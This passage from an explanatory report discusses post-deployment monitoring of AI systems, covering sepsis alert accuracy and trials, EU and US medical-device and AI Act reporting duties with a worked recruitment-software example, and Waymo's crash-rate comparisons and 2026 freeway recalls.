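| How staff respond to alerts | Within hours | Weekly or monthly |
| Accuracy | After patients leave and analysts identify the sepsis cases | Quarterly, and after every update |
| Deaths, complications and length of stay | After months or years | A planned study at introduction and after major changes |

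Hospitals need to check alert volume most often because a faulty data feed can overwhelm a ward within one shift. Even without a fault, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. They recommend muting repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. An early false alarm can mute a later alert that comes just before the patient becomes septic. A hospital that changes its muting rule should therefore measure accuracy again, even though the model is the same.

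Staff response can be poor even when the software is working as designed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Even a high acknowledgement rate doesn't show that staff acted on the alerts. In SCREEN, a trial of a simpler, rule-based sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the flagged patients, but only 14% of the flagged patients had a lactate test, a blood test used to assess sepsis, within 12 hours, compared with 10% on wards where the alerts were hidden. Hospitals should therefore track what staff do after an alert as well as how often they acknowledge it.

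Large health systems have enough sepsis cases to check an alert's accuracy often. Dutta and colleagues, who had about 240 cases a week, calculated it weekly for over five months and detected no drift. Changes in patient outcomes take much longer to detect. About 3% of the patients in SCREEN died in hospital, and its designers calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in mortality of less than one percentage point. A monthly chart of deaths at a single hospital would mostly show chance variation.

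Research has concentrated on the faster measurements. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts and found that only three measured patient outcomes in practice.

### When successful treatment looks like a false alarm

When clinicians act on a model's alerts, they change the outcomes that analysts use to judge the model. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 30 of those 100 would develop sepsis. Another 10 of the 900 unflagged patients also develop it. The model is then correct for 30% of the patients it flags, and it catches 30 of 40 cases, or 75%.

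If doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 18 of the 30 cases, the records will contain only 12 cases among the 100 flagged patients. The model then seems to be right about only 12% of the patients it flags, and to catch only 12 of 22 cases, or 55%. The model has not changed, and these figures are lower only because it helped doctors prevent the other 18 cases. An analyst who took the figures at face value might retrain the model or switch it off.

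Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true precision = observed precision − E/A

Precision is the share of flagged patients who would develop sepsis, A is the share of all patients whom the model flags, and E is the change in the overall sepsis rate that the model causes. In the example, E is −18/1,000 and A is 100/1,000, so the formula adds 18 percentage points to the observed precision of 12% and gives the true precision of 30%. In one simulation, the observed precision was wrong by about 65% when the model caused doctors to treat an extra 16% of patients.

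E is hard to estimate. The hospital has to know how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it because of the model. Analysts can estimate the treatment's effect from past records, but they have to assume that they have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and they can't test that assumption. The correction has also worked only in simulations so far, and it requires a single prediction per patient. Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes, so hospitals can't yet use the correction for it.

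Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is by adding recorded cases of sepsis. A common definition counts a patient as septic only if the patient shows signs of organ damage and staff order both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can create a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but prevented cases could have partly offset newly recorded ones.

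### Keeping a comparison group

Hospitals can measure accuracy most cleanly before staff see any alerts. Mass General Brigham ran the model silently first, so its alerts could not affect treatment. However, a silent test cannot show whether visible alerts would help patients, and its results become outdated.

A hospital can measure the benefit of sepsis alerts by randomly choosing which patients' alerts staff see. One emergency department did this in 2019 with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that staff received alerts for 285 patients, while the software logged alerts for 313 others without showing them to staff. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours when alerts were visible and also went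 to a pharmacist, compared with 3.0 hours when they were hidden. Patients whose alerts were visible also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following month. The model had poor accuracy in most outside tests but still sped up treatment in this department, probably because somebody was ready to act on the alerts.

Ansari and colleagues point out that a hospital could keep withholding some alerts at random for as long as it used a model. This would provide a steady supply of undistorted data, but once staff rely on the alerts, patients whose alerts are withheld might receive worse care. This ethical objection is much weaker for a new tool or a major update, when nobody knows whether the alerts do more good than harm.

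Another drawback of randomising patients is that the same staff treat both groups and may become more watchful with everyone. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, whole wards switch to the new tool in a random order until all have it. This design suits hospitals that want to introduce a tool everywhere but cannot train all their staff at once.

SCREEN was a trial of this kind, covering 60,055 ward admissions between 2019 and 2021. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjusting for time and differences between wards, the researchers estimated that the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15%. The adjustment matters because more wards had alerts later in the trial, when more patients were arriving with COVID-19. The researchers also found more cardiac-arrest calls, kidney replacement therapy and infections with *C. difficile*,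 a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, when alerts were visible. A hospital that tracked only deaths or time to antibiotics would miss these possible harms.

Staggered introduction works only once per tool, since no comparison wards remain at the end, and it requires many patients. *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* gives an intensive care example that needs 50 units and 24,750 patients over 22 months. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* describes a larger trial of two new risk scores, for sepsis and general deterioration, with a planned enrolment of 150,000 and a start date of February 2026.

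Most hospitals can more easily compare results before and after they switch on the alerts. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* did this for Epic's model in one health system and found that 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. The expected figure came from models trained on data from the previous 14 months, and the alerts had been visible for only four months. Anything else that changed in those four months could account for some of the difference.

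Adding a control group can change the conclusion of an evaluation. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a hospital tool that seemed to reduce deaths in a before-and-after comparison. When the researchers compared the trend with that of a control group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out that the tool had no effect.

Comparing patients by how quickly staff responded has a similar weakness. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of another alert system, TREWS, in which confirming an alert within three hours was associated with mortality 3.3 percentage points lower. But response times were not randomised, and slow responses may be more common on overstretched wards, where patients would do worse anyway.

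### Reporting by device class in the European Union

EU law requires manufacturers of medical devices to monitor them after sale, and the device's class determines how often they must submit one important report. The classes under the Medical Device Regulation run from I to III. Crowell's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* explains that they depend on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that almost all medical software is in at least class IIa. Software that informs decisions is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, so a sepsis alert would probably be in IIb or III.

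Manufacturers of devices in class IIa and above must write a *periodic safety update report*. It summarises the safety data, reassesses whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and estimates how many people use the device. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed longer intervals between reports (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations*, 2025; Arthur Cox, *MDR IVDR overview of the Commission's December 2025 proposed amendments*).

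| Device class | Current minimum | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| IIa | Every two years | When necessary |
| IIb and III | Every year | After the first year, then every two years or after a significant change |

The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on it in December. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes amendments that largely keep the Commission's text. National health ministers have agreed on a common position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*.

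The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that the reform preserves manufacturers' duty to monitor their devices continuously. This is a fair point, because a manufacturer could examine its data every week and still report every two years. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the association of German testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. Both groups have a financial interest, because MedTech Europe's members pay for the checks and some testing organisations earn money from them.

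For sepsis software, the concern about longer intervals between reports seems justified. Manufacturers must report serious incidents separately and much faster, but someone has to recognise the incident first. When a model fails to flag a patient, that patient looks like any other patient with sepsis. Staff are unlikely to blame the software, so a decline in accuracy may appear only in a planned analysis. Without a report due, a manufacturer has less reason to do that analysis and show it to an outside reviewer.

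A device's class, like the materiality of a bank model, does not fall when users add safeguards, but it does not reflect how fast the device changes. A hip implant and a sepsis model could be in the same class, although the implant's design may stay the same for a decade while hospitals retrain the model and change how they record data. The proposed report after a significant change helps with retraining, but not with gradual changes at the hospital.

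### Planned changes in the United States

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. Since late 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance, an arrangement designed for software that changes. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they might create. If a change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying again.

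For example, a manufacturer might get approval to retrain a sepsis model once a year, provided that the new version catches at least as many cases in tests and raises no more false alarms. Under such a plan, every update triggers a test. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the EU reform would let manufacturers agree on similar plans with the private bodies that certify devices.

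These plans cover only changes that the manufacturer makes, so they would not cover a drop in the model's accuracy after a hospital switches to a new laboratory system. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which metrics to track and what should prompt a closer look. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the FDA included plans for monitoring after release. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device, so these rules would not apply to it.

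*SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, gives an example of a monitoring plan. The hospital reviews the model every quarter, including its AUROC for different patient groups, and revalidates it if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. Specific thresholds like these are much more useful than a promise to "monitor performance", but they need to fit the hospital. If the 10% threshold means a relative change, a small hospital that normally sees 28 cases a quarter would cross it by chance in more than 60% of quarters.

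### Who can do the monitoring

Many hospitals do little monitoring of their own. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals (Nong et al., *Health Affairs*, 2025), 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. These figures may overstate regular monitoring, since a hospital could test a model once before launch and never again. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) argues that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that hospitals rarely have funding for the work.

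Much of the cost is staff time, because analysts have to extract the data and match each score to what happened later. Automated rules can label the sepsis cases with little staff time, but Wong and colleagues note that these labels do not fully agree with physicians' reviews. Dutta and colleagues checked their rules against 35 patient records, which is a sensible compromise. Having a physician review 385 suspected cases instead, at 15 minutes each, would take about 96 hours.

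Small hospitals also see too few sepsis cases to detect a decline in an alert's performance quickly, and more money would not change that. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study each had about nine cases a month. To detect a fall in the share of cases caught from 60% to 50%, a hospital needs about 385 cases before the change and 385 after it. Hospitals that small would need nearly three and a half years for each period, while MetroHealth, a large Cleveland hospital in Wong and colleagues' study, sees that many cases in under three months.

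This is the best argument for shared registries, in which many hospitals pool their results, or for having the vendor monitor all the hospitals that use its software. Forty small hospitals with nine cases each could collect 360 in a month. A vendor like Epic already supplies hundreds of hospitals and could notice a faulty update much sooner than any one of them. The two small hospitals got useful figures only because analysts at their parent organisation tested all nine of its hospitals together. However, *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a 2026 review of evidence on medical devices, finds that registries take substantial resources to set up and maintain, and that their coverage and data quality are often uneven.

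As with New York's pooled bias audits, the main objection is that an average can hide local failures. To catch 60% of cases, the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied the highest threshold could miss many cases that a lower one would catch. In the meta-analysis of Epic's first version, almost none of the variation between hospitals' results was due to chance.

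A model that separates patients with and without sepsis equally well at every hospital can still create very different workloads. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was almost the same in the smallest hospitals as in the academic ones, but sepsis occurred in 0.9% of visits at the smallest hospitals and 3.9% at the academic ones. If one threshold caught 82% of cases and wrongly flagged 19% of other patients at both, staff would examine about 27 flagged patients for each case detected at the small hospitals and about seven at the academic ones.

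The two approaches can be combined. Small hospitals can count their own alerts and staff responses, which requires no diagnosis and little statistical skill. A registry can measure accuracy and outcomes across groups of similar hospitals and look for outliers. It should probably be independent of the vendor, or at least open to outside researchers. Epic's own accuracy figures for the first version were well above what most outside researchers found, and hospitals had used the model for about three years before the Michigan study appeared.

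## The monitoring plan in the EU AI Act

EU medical device law sets how often manufacturers must submit a safety report. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, requires monitoring for many more kinds of system but sets no such interval. Its main monitoring duties cover *high-risk* systems, while general-purpose models have separate duties and a Code of Practice. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, exam marking and hiring. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a hiring use.

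### When the remaining risk is acceptable

In the European Commission's current text, Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who decides. In practice the provider decides first, and an authority may disagree later.

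Lawyers can read this standard more or less strictly. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links it to the principle in safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter in the training course Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, argues that any system meeting the Act's requirements is lawful, even if it only just meets them. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 3% of applicants, and an inexpensive change would cut that to 2%. The first reading would require the change, but the second might not. Article 9 partly supports the stricter reading, because it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

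Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate further risks using data from monitoring, so the provider must revise its estimate of residual risk if data collected after launch contradict it. However, the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. If an employer halves the time its recruiters spend on each application, for example, the provider may be able to do little more than warn against it.

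### What must be proportionate to risk

Article 72 requires the provider to set up a monitoring system proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the AI system. The "nature of the technology" probably includes whether a system keeps learning in use, which Recital 155 singles out as a reason for monitoring. The article doesn't specify whether "risks" means risks before or after safeguards. As in the worked example, a provider needs to use residual risk to decide when to check the software and inherent risk to decide when to test the people who review its output.

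Monitoring is part of the quality management system that Article 17 requires, and providers may also scale that system to the size of their organisation as long as they keep the necessary rigour and level of protection. Size is a reasonable basis for scaling paperwork but a poor guide to how much to measure, because a company with five employees can sell software that screens a million applicants.

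### From a bad sample to a report

Suppose that in spring 2028 a Dutch retailer (the deployer) receives 2,000 job applications a month, of which about 1,500 are unsuccessful. It uses software from a German company (the provider) that recommends which applications to reject, and a recruiter confirms each rejection. Every quarter, senior recruiters re-read 400 rejected applications without seeing the software's recommendations and count the applicants who met the job requirements.

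| Wrongful rejections | January sample | April sample |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a career break of over a year | 2 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| All other applicants | 10 of 340 | 11 of 340 |
| Total | 12 of 400 (3%) | 28 of 400 (7%) |

If nothing had changed, the totals would differ this much in only about one in a hundred comparisons. Nearly all of the increase is among people with career breaks. More women than men take long breaks, so the retailer may be indirectly discriminating by sex.

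The retailer looks for the cause in the software's logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications, and so that the provider and deployer can monitor the system. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so the recruitment company decides what its logs contain. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, suggests logging each output with information about how the system produced it, so that drift can be detected. The logs here include the software version, and they show that the problem began with an update on 14 February that treated career breaks as missing experience. This would have been harder to find if the logs had contained only dates and scores. People still had to re-read applications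 to establish that the rejections were wrong, because no log would have shown it.

Under Article 26, if the retailer has reason to think that using the software as instructed may put people's rights at risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the software. If it has identified a *serious incident*, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the retailer stops using the software, its recruiters have to sort 2,000 applications a month by hand. This gives it an incentive not to take the sample, because without the sample it is much less likely to find a reason to stop.

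The provider must then work out whether a serious incident has occurred. *Article 73*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the law, quotes the definition, which covers incidents and malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms. The retailer's recruiters confirmed every rejection, but the provider can't easily use that as a defence because the definition includes indirect causes. One listed harm is a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, including the law against sex discrimination. A higher error rate spread evenly across all applicants might not qualify, even if it hurt more people.

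Article 73 sets the deadline for reporting according to the kind of harm:

| Kind of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement (roughly, a breach affecting people in several EU countries) | 2 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including most breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

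These deadlines are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and it may send an incomplete report first. Providers have more time to report a death than a disruption of the power supply, so the deadlines don't depend only on severity. One plausible reason is that establishing why somebody died often takes longer, while other operators may need to know about a failing power grid at once.

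If the retailer's sample is ready on 3 April and the fault affects only Dutch applicants, the report is due by 18 April. If the provider checks its other customers and finds the same fault in France, Spain and Poland, it may have only two days. Under the article, the period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This may mean that the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to report, for instance because it can't reach the provider. A cautious provider would count from the date either of them first became aware and require its customers to pass on findings within a day or two.

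The provider reports to the Dutch authority because the incident happened in the Netherlands. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission and inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. These bodies can request the documentation they need through the authority. If the same company, or group of companies, developed both the recruitment software and the general-purpose model it runs on, the provider usually reports instead to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The AI Office then passes the information to the national authority where the provider is based.

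Meanwhile the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hamper a later search for the cause, so it should save a copy of the February version before releasing a fix. The findings then go into its Article 9 risk assessment, and it must decide whether the residual risk is still acceptable. It would also be sensible to add people with career breaks to the groups it tests before every update.

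The fault ran for seven weeks before anyone noticed and caused nearly 100 extra wrongful rejections. A deadline in days can do little to shorten that delay when the check takes place only once a quarter. None of the five articles requires the retailer to contact the people wrongly rejected, though it has their addresses and could offer to reconsider them.

Some providers have a narrower duty to report under Article 73. For example, the provider of a sepsis alert that counts as a medical device must report only breaches of fundamental rights law under that article. Medical device law covers other incidents.

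### The data that employers hold

The German company could not easily have found this fault by itself. If its contracts give it access to the logs, it knows what its software recommended, but only the employers know whom they rejected and why. Article 72 requires the provider to collect data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, including data that "may be provided by deployers". Deployers must inform the provider "where relevant", but neither requirement gives the provider a general right to deployers' data.

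The retailer must monitor the software "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the provider only tells customers to watch for unusual results, the retailer can probably comply without re-reading any applications. The provider could instead ask the retailer to re-read 400 applications a quarter and require it by contract to share the counts. But customers dislike extra work, and they may prefer a competitor that doesn't ask for it.

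Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months can't use them to compare this January with last January. To make annual comparisons, it would need to keep the logs for more than a year, or at least save the totals, though data protection law may limit how long it can keep records about individuals.

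Data on ethnicity and disability are especially hard to share. Article 4a, which the EU added in July 2026, lets deployers use such data to look for bias when this is strictly necessary and other data wouldn't be enough. It doesn't require them to look for bias. The deployer must not share the data with other parties, and must delete the data after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends. So an employer could probably tell the provider that the provider's software wrongly rejected 9% of disabled applicants, but couldn't send the records behind that figure. The provider would have to trust that each customer had defined disability and wrongful rejection in the same way.

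Sharing totals would still help small employers. A firm that rejects 40 people a month would need nearly a year of re-read applications for each period it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 7%. Twelve such firms together could collect enough in a month.

The largest gap may be in policing. The duties to collect and share monitoring data do not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. There are good reasons to keep investigations secret, but the exclusion means that the provider of a system that can contribute to someone's arrest may learn less about its mistakes than the provider of a system that sorts CVs.

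### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but left the text of Articles 9, 12, 26 and 73 unchanged.

| Duties | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Articles 9, 12 and 26 for sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9, 12 and 26 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
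| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 |

The last row means that providers had to start monitoring before the requirements they are supposed to monitor applied, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products.

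The earlier date probably makes little difference in practice, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launched recruitment software in October 2026 therefore seems to have few enforceable monitoring duties before December 2027, and it may have none after that if it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

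This exemption weakens monitoring because it leaves out the old, unchanged systems in which drift can build up for years, for example as more applicants write their CVs with chatbots. Many providers will lose the exemption when they release a major update, which gives them a reason to delay one.

The regulation also dropped the binding template for monitoring plans. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the original Act required the Commission to adopt a template and a list of required contents by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which the regulation's preamble describes as voluntary. According to the preamble, this gives providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their organisation. Providers must still include a plan in their technical documentation. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the last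 permitted day, recruitment companies will have three months to use it before their other duties begin.

Official help with the rest of the Act has also been late. Guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting form eight weeks later, and invited comments until 7 November. Delays to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were one of the main reasons for the new dates. A provider that follows these technical standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

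### Flexibility or guesswork

The Act is right not to set one interval for every high-risk system. A university that uses software to mark exams twice a year should check it after each exam session, since monthly checks would be pointless. Even a sensible minimum can become the amount of checking that everybody does, as may have happened with New York's yearly audit of hiring tools.

But a provider can't tell from the word "proportionate" whether quarterly samples are enough, and an authority would find it hard to prove that they aren't until something has gone wrong. The uncertainty also favours companies that do less. A company that asks its customers to re-read 400 applications a quarter and one that asks for nothing can both call their plans proportionate, but the second company's product is cheaper.

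The loss of the binding template matters mainly because a compulsory list of contents could have made every provider state and justify its own interval between checks, giving authorities a plan they could assess. The template might never have specified an interval itself. In the Dutch example, each quarterly sample has about a 74% chance of detecting the rise from 3% to 7%. By the formula for imperfect checks in the worked example, the fault would last about two and a half months on average and cause around 150 extra wrongful rejections. Monthly samples of the same size would cut these rejections to about 50. At five minutes per application, monthly sampling would take 400 hours a year instead of 133, and it would raise more false alarms.

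People can reasonably disagree about whether sparing 100 applicants per fault is worth 267 hours of recruiters' time a year, especially if faults are rare. The Commission could ask for these figures in its voluntary template without prescribing an interval. Authorities could then question any provider whose plan left the figures out.

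## Crash rates and stop decisions for driverless cars

Crashes are easier to count than wrongly rejected job applicants, because they leave damaged cars, police reports and injured people. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, therefore has unusually good data on the harm its AI does. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents that injured nobody. The ban is compatible with the low average crash rate, because an average over millions of miles can hide a dangerous fault that appears only in rare situations.

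### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo measures exposure in miles driven, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if each car drives as safely as before. It compares its crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers, which is based on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

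The comparison leaves minor bumps out of its main results because human drivers often don't report them, while Waymo has to report almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. The main results focus on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault.

About 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. It also adjusts the rate for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each. Their average is four, but if Waymo's cars do 90% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.6. The actual benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

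| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals here treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

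The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the published figures don't include how often another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

### Objections to the comparison

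Beating the average human driver may seem a low bar for a driverless car, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo says it uses this benchmark because it wants to measure the change from the status quo, and because nobody has good figures for how many miles sober drivers cover. Insurance data suggest that the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of their advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

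The correction for unreported crashes matters more. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction with no such correction. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so its cars could look more or less safe than they are, depending on what share of their driving they do then.

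Critics can also object that Waymo chose the outcomes and methods used to judge its own safety, and that it supplies the mileage. But the crash reports go to a federal regulator, anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations, and the methods have passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so both could be right, but the Austin result is a good reason for outsiders to do the analysis too.

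The main weakness for monitoring is that Waymo pools crash data from every software version since its driverless service began. If a new version had doubled the injury crash rate from April to June 2026, when the cars drove about 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have slipped only from 82% to 79%. Waymo would expect about 34 injury crashes in that many miles, enough to notice a doubling within a quarter. Its argument that splitting the data leaves too few crashes to compare is true only for serious injuries.

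### Deaths are still too rare to compare

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles of driving it would take to prove that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three from the worked example, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before anyone could claim, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

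Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that driverless cars are 20% safer. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, driving that far would take more than 50 years.

A larger improvement would show up sooner. If Waymo's cars prevent 80% of deaths, 578 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they are safer than average, and Waymo could drive that far in about a year and a half. The result also depends on the death rate used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, but a national rate includes rural roads and freeways, which differ from the streets where Waymo mostly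 drives. For now, Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

Even serious injuries are too rare to measure in a single small market. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance.

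### The freeway incidents of 2026

Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, describes the freeway incidents that led to a recall. In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

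Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and in May it did so the next day. On 8 June, the company's Safety Board decided to issue a recall. The recall was a software update, which Waymo installed itself because it owned all 3,871 affected vehicles. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

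The fix did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of the attempt spread widely.

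On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's state permit, barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). By 17 November, when the order became public, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its markets outside California, where the DMV has no authority. Its cars continued to run on surface streets.

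Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles. It had no permanent fix by the end of the month, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision and that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

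Several bodies could stop the cars or require changes:

| Who | Power | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Restrict where the cars drive | Freeway restrictions in April and May |
| Waymo's Safety Board | Decide on a recall | Construction-zone recall in June |
| California DMV | Restrict or suspend the state permit | Freeway ban in November |
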